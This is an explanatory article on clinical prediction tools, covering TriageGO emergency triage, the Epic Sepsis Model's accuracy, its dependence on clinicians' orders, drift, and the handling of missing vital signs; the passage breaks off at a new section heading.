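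The steady admission rate still shows that TriageGO was choosing patients at lower risk than the average level 3 patient. In the records from the early test, 18.9% of level 3 patients were admitted. If TriageGO had moved down 10,492 such patients at random, nearly 2,000 of them would have been admitted. The rate for the low-acuity group would then have been at least 6%, even if nobody else in it was admitted. Yale's level 3 patients may differ from those in the test, but not by enough to explain a rate below 4%.

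It is much harder to conclude that the patients TriageGO moved to lower levels came to no harm. "Below 4%" is only an upper limit, so the admission rate among low-acuity patients could have doubled and still stayed under it. If 2% of them had needed admission before and 3.9% after, admissions would have risen from about 400 to 1,260, and about 7% of the patients added to the group would have needed admission.

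Admission is also a poor measure of harm. A patient admitted from the fast-track area may not have been harmed by starting there. If fast-track staff send a patient with a torn aorta home with painkillers, that patient does not count as an admission, so a potentially fatal mistake slightly improves the rate. The triage level may also influence who is admitted.

Serious errors could also be too rare to show up in the admission rate. If 1 in 1,000 of the extra low-acuity patients had a dangerous illness that staff would have caught in time at level 3, that would be ten patients in six months. Even if all ten were eventually admitted, the admission rate would rise by only 0.03 percentage points.

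This matters most for chest pain. Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a republished news article that quotes the study at length, reports that chest pain became more common among low-acuity patients after the change. Younger patients tended to move to lower levels and older patients to higher ones. A low level is right for most young people with chest pain. The few exceptions would appear mainly as return visits and deaths in the following weeks, and the study did not follow patients long enough to find them. It also did not count patients who were harmed after being given a lower level than a nurse alone would have chosen.

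### Did TriageGO cause the changes?

The study compared each department's results before and after the program was introduced. It did not randomly assign departments or patients to the program, so anything else that changed in the meantime could have caused any difference in results.

Seasonal differences are one possible explanation. The three departments started using TriageGO at different times between 19 May 2021 and 4 April 2023. For a department that started on either of those dates, the "before" period covers a winter and the "after" period covers a summer. Winter brings more pneumonia and influenza, and the winter of 2020–21 also brought COVID-19. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that seasonal patterns could have affected their results.

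A milder season could hardly increase the share of low-acuity patients by half, though, and Johns Hopkins saw a similar jump when it introduced the program several years earlier. TriageGO therefore almost certainly caused most of the shift in levels. Its role in the rise from 78.8% to 83.1% is less certain, because that change is much smaller and a different mix of critical illnesses could have produced it. Some critical illnesses are easier to recognize at the front desk than others. If the departments had started using TriageGO in random order, with those still waiting as a comparison group, the researchers could have separated the program's effect from changes in the mix of patients.

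The maker also funded the study, and Hinson, one of its authors, earns royalties from the program. These ties are no reason to think the figures are wrong, but they may have affected which figures the researchers collected. The study lacks a count of harm among patients whose level went down, which is the figure a skeptic would most want.

### Nurses who agreed with the program

Taylor and colleagues also found that nurses who agreed with the program's recommendations most often generally outperformed the program working alone, while those who agreed least often always did worse than it. A hospital manager could easily conclude that nurses should agree more often.

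The conclusion does not follow. Suppose the program picks the right level for 80% of patients, one nurse is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and neither nurse ever looks at the screen. If their mistakes are unrelated to the program's, the better nurse and the program will both be right for 72% of patients (0.9 × 0.8), and the weaker nurse and the program for 48%. They will sometimes agree on the same wrong level, but that adds at most 2 points for the better nurse and 8 for the weaker one. So the better nurse agrees with the program more often and is more accurate than it, while the weaker nurse agrees less often and is less accurate. This is the pattern seen at Yale, and it can arise even when the program has no influence on the nurses.

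The researchers make the same point in a passage Jikguard quotes, writing that the nurses who agreed most may have had "greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (the decision-support program).

The result is also a reason not to tell good nurses to agree with the program more often. A nurse and the program can differ in accuracy only on the patients they disagree about. If the high-agreement nurses were more accurate than the program overall, they must have been right more often than it was when they overrode it, and forcing them to accept every recommendation would have made their triage worse.

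To learn how the program affects a nurse's judgment, a hospital would need to record the nurse's own level before showing the recommendation, or hide the recommendation for a random share of patients. The early project at Johns Hopkins came close to this, because nurses also assigned an ordinary ESI level, which matched the program's in 80% of cases. The other 20% must include patients whom the program rated less urgent than the nurse did, and their outcomes would be the most direct evidence available on harmful downgrades. AHRQ's summary gives the overall match but not those outcomes.

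### The 2026 economic evaluation

In June 2026, Levin and colleagues used the Yale visits to estimate what TriageGO is worth to a hospital. They excluded the 2.2% of patients who left before staff decided what to do with them. The median stay had fallen from 311 to 292 minutes, and after adjusting for other factors, they attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to TriageGO. Visits rose by 9.6%, and revenue rose from $138.3 million to $153.7 million.

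How much of that is profit depends on how one counts costs. If most of an emergency department's costs are fixed, because it needs staff whether or not patients come, the extra visits add little cost and the operating margin grows by $12.6 million. If every visit costs the same average amount, the margin grows by $0.9 million. The researchers measured revenue but estimated costs, starting from an assumed margin of 5.8%.

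The larger figure, $12.6 million, probably overstates TriageGO's benefit. It includes the whole 9.6% increase in visits, but in the evaluation's own model, shortening stays by 5% lets a full department see about 5% more patients. US emergency visits were also recovering from their pandemic low when the first department started using TriageGO. Under the same model, a 5% increase in visits would be worth about $5.6 million.

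Danaher, which owns Beckman Coulter and Radiometer, paid for the evaluation. Levin and Hinson work for one of its subsidiaries and receive royalties from TriageGO. Two more of the eight authors worked for Danaher companies, and another two, including Taylor, report research funding from Beckman Coulter. The remaining two report no conflicts.

The calculation does not include harm to patients. It has no entry for a late diagnosis or a lawsuit, and the researchers say they did not model the patient's perspective. If fast-track staff mistakenly send someone home and that person returns two days later, the model counts a second visit and adds its revenue to the total.

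## The Epic Sepsis Model: missed patients, late alerts and drift

The published studies of TriageGO do not count the patients it wrongly steered to a lower urgency level. The Epic Sepsis Model is an early-warning score used in hundreds of US hospitals. Its most dangerous errors are missed alerts, and researchers have come closer to counting those.

The Epic Sepsis Model runs inside Epic Systems' electronic health record software. Every 15 to 20 minutes, it uses the data in a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis. Staff get an alert if the score reaches a cut-off the hospital chose. The first version, released in 2018, is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and converts the sum into a probability. Epic derived the weights from 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organizations.

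### The 2021 test at Michigan

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model's score reached the hospital's cut-off of 6 in 18% of stays.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
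| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 | 12.1% |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 | 5.4% |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 | 6.6% |

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. The second row shows that the absence of an alert was only weak evidence that a patient didn't have sepsis. A patient's risk was 6.6%, or 1 in 15, before the nurse looked at the model, and still 5.4%, or 1 in 18, if no alert came.

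Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports a negative predictive value of 95%, meaning that 95% of patients without an alert did not have sepsis. This figure makes the same result sound much better, but a tool that never alerted anyone would have scored 93.4%, because that is the share of all the patients who did not have sepsis.

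Staff also learned little from many of the correct alerts. Of the 843 septic patients the model flagged, clinicians had given 660 antibiotics on time. An alert might have helped the other 183, but staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find each one.

### Epic's reply and the definition of sepsis

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that Michigan had picked a low cut-off, which suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It said every hospital should tune the model before using it. Epic also argued that staff might have missed the 183 patients without the model.

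If the cut-off was too low, that would explain the false alarms but make the 1,709 missed cases harder to defend, because a higher cut-off could not have reduced that number and would probably have increased it. The cut-off also cannot explain the AUROC of 0.63, which does not depend on it.

Different definitions of sepsis explain more of the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says that Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Michigan used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, given its definition. However, hospitals differ in how they bill for sepsis, and clinicians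 miss some cases. If nobody recognizes a patient's sepsis or bills for it, the patient is free of sepsis under Epic's definition, and the absence of an alert counts as a correct result.

The number of sepsis cases depends heavily on the definition used. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the Boston area and found 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 cases.

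### How a model learns from clinicians' orders

A model can appear to predict sepsis when it has mostly learned to detect that a doctor suspects it. Suppose a doctor sees a flushed, confused patient at 10:00, suspects sepsis, and orders antibiotics, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) and a lactate test (lactate rises when organs are short of oxygen). The orders enter the record at once. Because patients with such orders had sepsis far more often in past records, the trained model gives the orders a large weight. At 10:20 the score jumps and an alert appears. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 18:00, the alert will count in an evaluation as a warning more than seven hours ahead, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis when it appeared.

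Patients whom nobody yet suspects of having sepsis have no such orders, so their scores are lower, even though an alert would be most useful for them.

Epic's first version used antibiotics as an input. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis, to find out how much the model depended on clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the sign that clinicians had recognized the illness. In 85% of the septic stays, that order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers then tested the model three times, changing only which scores they counted.

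| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity at a cut-off of 6 | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The model flagged one in five septic patients before clinicians acted. The table also shows that the choice of which scores to count can change the AUROC by more than the difference between Epic's figure and Michigan's.

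The use of orders does not explain the entire fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Early in a stay the record contains less information of every kind, and cutting the record short leaves fewer scores and so fewer chances of a high one. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Any model would probably have lost about 0.09, so the remaining 0.06 of the 0.15 fall is a fairer rough estimate of what Epic's model lost because it relied on clinicians.

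The AUROC also varied with the type of order. It was 0.53 when the researchers counted only scores from before the blood culture order, and 0.61 when they counted only scores from before the fluids order. This fits the explanation, since doctors often order a blood culture because they strongly suspect sepsis.

### The problem in mathematical form

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, set out the problem formally. Let *A* be the time of the alert, *R* the time of the first recorded sign that clinicians suspect the illness, and *E* the time at which the patient meets the criteria. Then:

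*E* − *A* = (*R* − *A*) + (*E* − *R*)

The left side is the lead time that studies usually report. In the example above, it is 7 hours 40 minutes, the sum of −20 minutes (the alert came after the doctor's order) and 8 hours (the order came before the criteria were met). Only the first term on the right measures how long before the doctor's order the alert came. Yang, Jiao and colleagues prove that a model can predict sepsis perfectly, with an arbitrarily long lead time, even when every alert comes after clinicians have acted.

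A clinician's suspicion also gets into the data through the tests they order. Suppose clinicians suspect sepsis in 80% of the patients who will develop it and in 10% of the others. They order a blood culture for 90% of the patients they suspect and for 20% of the rest, perhaps as routine. Then 76% of the future sepsis patients have a culture order, compared with 27% of the others. The difference of 49 percentage points is the product of two differences, 0.8 − 0.1 and 0.9 − 0.2. If either is zero, the order carries no information about sepsis. Training favors any input that improves prediction, whether that information comes from the patient's body or from the clinician's judgment.

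A further result is that a model of this kind can add no information beyond the clinician's judgment and the model's other inputs. The proof assumes that the order carries no information about the patient beyond the clinician's suspicion, which will not always be true. Yang, Jiao and colleagues also accept that passing on an existing judgment can be useful. An alert at 10:20 gives the ordering doctor no new information, but it might inform a nurse who has just come on shift.

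Epic's model is not the only one that depends on staff behavior. Yang, Jiao and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and the activity of the care team. Without vital signs, laboratory results or clinical notes, these models came close to the published accuracy of models that used the full record.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It consists of decision trees built one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, each of which had trained it on its own patients. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version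 on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the second version's AUROC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90.

That is a large improvement, and it suggests that the new version depends much less on clinicians' orders. The evidence from Mass General Brigham is more mixed. Dutta and colleagues ran the revised model in shadow mode, so nobody on the wards saw its scores. Under Sepsis-3, a definition common in research, the AUROC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they counted only scores from before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

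The four systems in the other study had no such drop, possibly because their alerts were live. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a lactate test, the high score comes before the order, so the model appears to have detected possible sepsis before the doctor did. That may be a real benefit, but it can also make the model look better than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics, so an alert that leads to both helps the patient meet the criteria for sepsis and the prediction count as correct.

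The revised model still misses many patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the hospitals at cut-offs that identified 60% of sepsis cases, so 40% had no alert before onset. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The researchers also left out patients who became septic in their first hour without a blood count result, because Epic advises against relying on the score that early. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. With those cases included, the model gave a usable warning before onset in about 42% of cases (60% of the remaining 70%). Many of the excluded patients were septic on arrival or soon after, so no tool could have warned staff much earlier. The definition of sepsis also leaves out patients whose infection nobody treated, which makes the sensitivity look better than it is.

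Hospitals have been slow to switch to the revised model. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organizations with 731 hospitals using it, and more than 100 organizations still using the original.

### Why accuracy varies between hospitals

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. Part of that spread comes from the choice of scores, but hospitals also differ in their patients. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. The researchers suggested that the model may be most useful in hospitals whose patients are less sick, although it is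 meant to find the sickest patients.

The likely reason is that sepsis is harder to pick out among patients who are already very ill. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Most of these patients were easy to distinguish from those with sepsis, which helped raise the overall AUROC to 0.89. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, it was 0.75. The same effect may explain some of the variation across the four health systems. The highest AUROC, 0.92, came from MetroHealth in Cleveland, where half of the encounters lasted about five hours or less. A hospital that wants to know how well the tool will work on its wards should ask for its accuracy on ward patients.

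These figures also use each patient's highest score, whereas a nurse sees one score at a time. When Wong, Currey and colleagues judged each score separately by whether sepsis followed within four hours, sensitivity at the same cut-offs fell from 60% to between 25% and 44%.

The right cut-off also differs between hospitals. To identify 60% of cases, Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan used Emory's cut-off, its staff would get fewer false alarms, but the model would miss more septic patients and nothing on the screen would show that it had missed them.

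### April 2020: Michigan pauses the alerts

Michigan admitted its first COVID-19 patients in March 2020. Within weeks, nurses reported more sepsis alerts than they could handle, and the hospital paused the alerts in April.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked the nurses' impression by counting alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They used the same cut-off of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

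Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in the letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the episode to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. Before 2020, a feverish inpatient with fast breathing quite often had a bacterial infection. In April 2020, a virus often caused the same signs, so in this view the extra alerts were false. Singh, who chaired the committee that switched the alerts off, co-wrote the letter.

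The other explanation is that alerts rose because the patients were sicker. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and patients having planned operations, such as knee surgery, rarely trigger a sepsis alert. Singh also co-wrote the 24-hospital study, which favors this explanation for the rising share. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals* sets out both explanations.

Cancelled operations can explain at most part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts, because removing patients from a hospital cannot add alerts. Even if none of the missing 3,525 patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced the same 953 alerts a day as before, equal to 14% of those remaining. The other 410 alerts a day must come from patients who scored higher than earlier patients had. Many of these patients were in danger, since more than a quarter of people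 hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. But a patient can be in danger from a virus without having the bacterial sepsis that most hospitals' alert procedures are designed for.

Settling the question would require knowing how many of the extra alerts were correct, which Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure. Kamran and colleagues cite later work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. This counts against the idea that the signs had stopped working, but the cut-off of 6 may still have become unsuitable. If COVID-19 added 3 points to every infected patient's score, the ranking among those patients would stay the same, but far more of them would pass 6. Both explanations are probably partly right.

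Pausing the model meant losing all of its alerts. This probably did patients little harm, because the model had been flagging only about one in five septic patients before clinicians acted. Pausing a more accurate tool would be a much harder decision.

### Four kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in a tool's recommendations or accuracy. It can happen in at least four ways, which need different repairs.

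Drift in patients means that a hospital's mix of patients changes, while the link between each clinical sign and the illness stays the same. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of a city hospital that buys rural practices and begins to admit their patients. The model may be less accurate for the rural patients because the data used to develop it included few people like them.

A change in the relation between signs and outcomes is more serious, because the model's weights become wrong even for familiar patients. COVID-19 may have changed this relation for fever, and new treatments can change it more gradually. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* gives the example of a heart disease risk model that became inaccurate over time, most likely because more people were taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Patients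 with the same age and blood pressure as before now had a lower risk than the model predicted.

Drift in recording occurs when patients and diseases stay the same but staff record them differently. In October 2015, US hospitals switched their diagnosis codes from ICD-9 to ICD-10. In *AI Gone Astray* (2022), Yang, Karstens and colleagues tested how the switch could affect a sepsis model. They could not obtain Epic's model, so they built substitutes from its published list of inputs, using intensive care records from one Boston hospital. They trained the substitutes on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on patients from later years.

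| Substitute model | AUROC, 2008–2010 | AUROC, 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.729 | 0.525 |
| Neural network without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.633 |

The neural network ended up little better than guessing, and removing the diagnosis codes prevented most of the decline. Yang, Karstens and colleagues conclude that the switch of codes was a major cause. But removing the codes made almost no difference to the logistic regression, which is closer to what Epic sold at the time, so something else must have made its performance worse. One possible cause is that, over the decade, staff took fewer samples for bacterial tests in the first hours of intensive care. Because the definition of sepsis depends partly on when staff take samples, the average recorded onset moved from 9 hours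 into the stay to 12. The models were never retrained, so these results are closer to a worst case than to the usual one.

Software changes can make a model less accurate. The supplement describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. It deteriorated suddenly when the hospital replaced its data management program, because the new program stored the same measurements in a slightly different form. Updating the model itself can also change how it behaves. Epic's first version alerted Michigan's staff at a score of 6, while the revised version needed a cut-off of 14 to identify 60% of cases, so hospitals can't assume that an old cut-off will work the same way in a new version.

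A single event can cause several kinds of drift at once. If a hospital adds a lactate test to the standard orders for every admission, it changes both what staff record and what the order means. A model that uses a lactate order as a sign that clinicians suspect sepsis will at first overestimate every admitted patient's risk. If the hospital then retrains the model, the order will lose its weight, leaving the model with one less useful predictor.

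### When successful treatment teaches the wrong lesson

The usual remedy for drift is retraining the tool on data from recent patients. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) notes that this is common for sepsis tools. Retraining also carries a risk, because the tool has already helped to treat those patients.

Suppose a group of patients shares a pattern of fever, fast pulse and falling blood pressure, and 10% deteriorate if they get early antibiotics and 30% if they don't. Before the hospital has a prediction model, staff treat 20% of these patients early, so 26% deteriorate. A model trained on those records estimates their risk at 26%. The alert cut-off is 15%, so the model produces an alert for each of them. Staff respond by giving 90% of them early antibiotics, and only 12% deteriorate.

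After a year the hospital retrains the model on its latest records, which show that 12% of patients with this pattern deteriorate. That is below the cut-off, so the alerts stop. The figure is accurate, but it is that low because the alerts led staff to treat these patients promptly. If staff go back to treating 20% early, 26% deteriorate again, which is 140 more patients in every 1,000 than with the alerts. Staff who have come to rely on the alerts may treat even fewer. The next retraining would pick up the higher risk and restore the alerts, but only after those patients had been harmed.

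Yang, Jiao and colleagues treat this as a causal problem, because treatment after recognition changes the outcome that the model predicts. More data of the same kind would not solve it, since the records would not show what happens to such patients without an alert.

It is uncertain whether the feedback loop affects Epic's model. The first version has fixed weights, so the loop cannot change it unless someone rebuilds it. The revised version is more exposed, because hospitals train it on their own records, some of which come from periods when alerts were already running. The direction of the effect is also unclear. Early antibiotics can prevent the organ damage that the definition of sepsis requires, which would train the model to score such patients as low risk. But alerts also lead staff to take more cultures and give more antibiotics, which increases the number of recorded cases and would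 train the model to score such patients as high risk. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates at their four sites stayed close to historical levels after the revised model arrived. This is only mildly reassuring, because the older version had already been producing alerts at all four sites.

### Why nobody complains about missing alerts

In April 2020, Michigan's nurses noticed the excess alerts, and the hospital acted within about four weeks of its first COVID-19 patient. Drift that caused too few alerts would probably have taken much longer to find.

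In an average week in 2018–19, the model flagged 153 stays at Michigan, including 18 or 19 of the 56 with sepsis. If drift doubled the number of alerts, staff would see about 306 a week and would notice within days. If drift instead halved the sensitivity and left the false alarms unchanged, the model would miss about nine more septic patients a week, but total alerts would fall only from 153 to 144. A weekly count of that size varies by about 12 in either direction by chance alone. No single nurse would notice the drop, because it would be spread over all the wards of a large hospital.

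As with overtriage, staff discover a false alarm when they check the patient, and ten in a shift give them reason to complain. When the model fails to alert, staff may diagnose the sepsis hours later and are likely to blame the delay on a difficult case. Someone has to look up the patient's earlier scores to connect the delay with the software. Statistical monitoring can detect a change in the model's performance sooner, but it needs a reliable record of which patients had sepsis.

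If false alarms fall along with correct ones, staff may even welcome the drift. Nurses are interrupted less often, a larger share of alerts may be correct, and a manager trying to reduce alert fatigue sees the alert statistics improve.

The change of diagnosis codes could have had this effect. A model trained on the old codes would have stopped receiving the inputs for heart failure, diabetes and kidney disease in October 2015. If those illnesses had raised a patient's score, every patient with one would have scored lower from then on, and some would have dropped below the cut-off. Yang, Karstens and colleagues measured only the AUROC, so their results do not show whether their models' scores rose or fell. The neural network's AUROC fell from 0.723 in 2011–2013 to 0.578 in 2014–2016, and a hospital using it could have detected that decline only by comparing its scores with patients' outcomes.

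## Missing and out-of-date vital signs

When US hospitals changed their diagnosis codes, models trained on the old codes lost some of their inputs for every patient at once. A tool can also lack current data on a single patient, because nobody has recently counted the patient's breathing rate or because the count hasn't reached the software. Most tools produce a score anyway. If the patient's last readings were normal but their condition has since worsened, the score will be too low.

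### How a measurement reaches the software

On a typical ward, a nurse or an assistant takes the vital signs and enters them in the electronic record. An interface copies the readings to the scoring program, which uses them the next time it runs and sends a new score back to the record. Suppose a nurse measures a patient at 14:00, deals with another patient, and enters the readings at 15:10. If the program runs on the hour, the readings first affect the score at 16:00, when they are two hours old.

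Staff often enter vital signs late on busy shifts. In CODEX Learning Hub's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, says that staff sometimes take everyone's vital signs first and enter them later, and that the delay can grow when patients are sicker. The software's data may therefore be oldest when the ward most needs a warning. *Development and Comparative Performance of Physiologic Monitoring Strategies in the Emergency Department* cites studies that link late or wrong entries to medical errors and harm. Handheld devices help because staff can enter vital signs at the bedside. *Motif discovery in hospital ward vital signs observation networks* cites evidence that electronic entry makes observations more timely.

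Sometimes a vital sign is missing because nobody measured it. *Clinical Evaluation of a Real-Time Wearable System for Monitoring In-Hospital Ambulatory Patients* followed 144 patients with COVID-19, of whom 38 died in hospital. When the patients were not wearing a monitor, a quarter of the gaps between nurses' observations lasted 4.6 to 15 hours.

Tests on old records can hide these delays. If researchers sort the readings by the time of measurement, the model in the example gets the 14:00 readings at 14:00. In live use it would not get them until 16:00, so the test makes its warnings look earlier than they would be.

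### What software does with a gap

The simplest way to handle a missing value is to carry the last one forward. COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, keeps each value until a new one arrives. A model from Northwell Health in New York keeps it for at most 12 hours. Carrying values forward is reasonable for a blood test that changes slowly, but a breathing rate can change within minutes.

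If a patient has no earlier value, the program may insert a typical one. COMPOSER uses an average, which usually means assuming the patient is well. In the data behind the Northwell model, the average patient had a pulse of 81, a breathing rate of 18, a systolic pressure of 128 and a temperature of 36.8°C, all of which score 0 on NEWS2.

A program can also estimate the missing value from the patient's other measurements. A patient with a fever and a fast pulse probably breathes fast too, so an estimate will often be closer to the true value than an average. Some models don't need the missing value filled in. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* used averages for three of its models but not for its gradient-boosted decision trees. Such trees usually learn which branch to use when a value is missing.

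Some developers avoid the problem by excluding patients with incomplete data. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models for triage patients* removed people with missing or extreme values and concedes that this may have biased the model. A hospital that uses such a model still has to decide what to do when a patient arrives without a blood pressure reading.

If staff can't tell whether a patient's confusion is new, the Royal College of Physicians tells them to treat it as new, which adds 3 points to the NEWS2 score and prompts an urgent review. Assuming the worst about every missing measurement would be safe for the individual patient, but it would produce so many false alarms that staff might stop responding.

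The last option is to give no score, as COMPOSER does for unfamiliar data.

### How a NEWS2 score of 9 becomes a 3

Suppose an alert patient, breathing room air, is getting worse. A nurse takes a full set of observations but enters only the pulse and temperature before leaving to help someone else. The software fills in the other three vital signs from that morning's readings. The points in the table follow the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

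| Measurement | Current value | Points | Value the software uses | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 25 | 3 | 18 (old) | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation | 93% | 2 | 96% (old) | 0 |
| Systolic pressure | 105 | 1 | 118 (old) | 0 |
| Pulse | 112 | 2 | 112 | 2 |
| Temperature | 38.2°C | 1 | 38.2°C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **9** | | **3** |

A score of 9 requires continuous monitoring and an emergency team, whereas at a score of 3 the next observations may be six hours away. The breathing rate of 25 would have prompted an urgent review whatever the total score, but the old value of 18 does not. Because the score is low, staff also have a reason to wait before taking the measurements that would correct it.

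Filling the gaps with normal values, or leaving them blank and adding up the rest, would give the same score of 3. Displaying a range would be more honest. Each of the three missing measurements can add between 0 and 3 points, so the patient's true score is between 3 and 12. A nurse who saw that range would know to finish the observations.

### Night checks that software cancels

Nurses wake many ward patients at night to take their vital signs. Poor sleep has risks, including delirium, so two research groups built models to find patients who could safely sleep through the night. When a model wrongly predicts that a patient will stay stable, this has a similar effect to lowering the patient's urgency, and cancelling the checks removes the readings that would have revealed the mistake.

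In 2019, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) tested their model in a randomized trial of 1,930 admissions to a general medical service. For half of the admissions, the software notified the doctor when it predicted at least a 90% chance of normal overnight vital signs. The doctor could then cancel the night checks or dismiss the message. Patients had an average of 0.97 checks a night with the tool and 1.41 without it. Scaletta, a hospital physician who summarized the trial, reports that the tool gave patients 23 more minutes of opportunity to sleep (4.95 hours instead of 4.57). Delirium, the main outcome, affected 11% of patients with the tool and 13% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

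NEJM Clinician reports that the tool correctly identified 84% of normal nights and 70% of abnormal ones. ACSH's *To Sleep, Perchance to Dream* quotes the trial paper as saying that 94% of the nights above the 90% cut-off were normal. So about 6 in every 100 patients the tool recommended leaving asleep would have had an abnormal reading, although many abnormal readings are harmless.

The trial found no sign that this harmed patients. With the tool, there were 49 transfers to intensive care and 2 emergency calls for a resuscitation team, compared with 47 and 9 without it. These numbers are too small to rule out a true increase of about 2 transfers per 100 admissions. The number of transfers is also a poor measure of delays, because a patient who deteriorates at 1:00 counts as one transfer whether staff find them at 1:30 or 6:00.

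The Northwell model is more cautious. In *Let Sleeping Patients Lie*, Tóth, Meytlis and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on the records of about 2 million hospital visits. At 10 p.m. it uses the patient's age and earlier vital signs, in sequence, to predict whether an early-warning score will reach 7, the hospitals' threshold for intervention, before 6 a.m. At the least strict of three cut-offs, it would let patients sleep without overnight checks on half of all nights and would wrongly classify about 2 nights in 10,000 as stable. The second figure is small partly because unstable nights are rare, but the model also misclassified only 1.29% of the unstable nights as stable, whereas cancelling half of all checks at random would have missed 50%.

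Tóth and colleagues examined the 132 nights that the model got wrong in one test. The patients' vital signs had been steady for three days and then worsened suddenly, so the earlier readings gave no warning. In 77% of these cases the score only just reached 7. The researchers suggest that nurses on their rounds could spot most such patients by looking at them, or that a heart monitor could wake staff. An alarm set at 110 beats a minute would have caught 113 of the 132.

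In these tests, nurses had woken the patients as usual, so the researchers could compare each prediction with real readings. To make the test more realistic, when the model predicted a stable night, they hid that night's readings from its later predictions, because a hospital using the model would not have them. Once the checks stop, nobody can count the model's errors, and no test on old records can fix that. The model had not entered clinical use when the study appeared, and the study's outcome was the early-warning score rather than death or intensive care.

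A hospital could check a random sample of the patients whom the model calls stable, but it would find errors slowly. If nurses checked one in 20 of these patients, they would find about one wrong prediction per 100,000 patient-nights. Northwell's hospitals supplied 175,618 patient-nights in the four-month test, so at that rate their nurses would find five or six wrong predictions a year. That is enough to detect a tenfold increase in the model's error rate, but not a doubling.

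Cancelled checks also affect other hospital software. A sepsis model that carries values forward will keep using the 10 p.m. readings all night. Its score may stay low and steady until morning, which looks the same on the screen as a stable patient's score.

### CONCERN: a score based on how often nurses check

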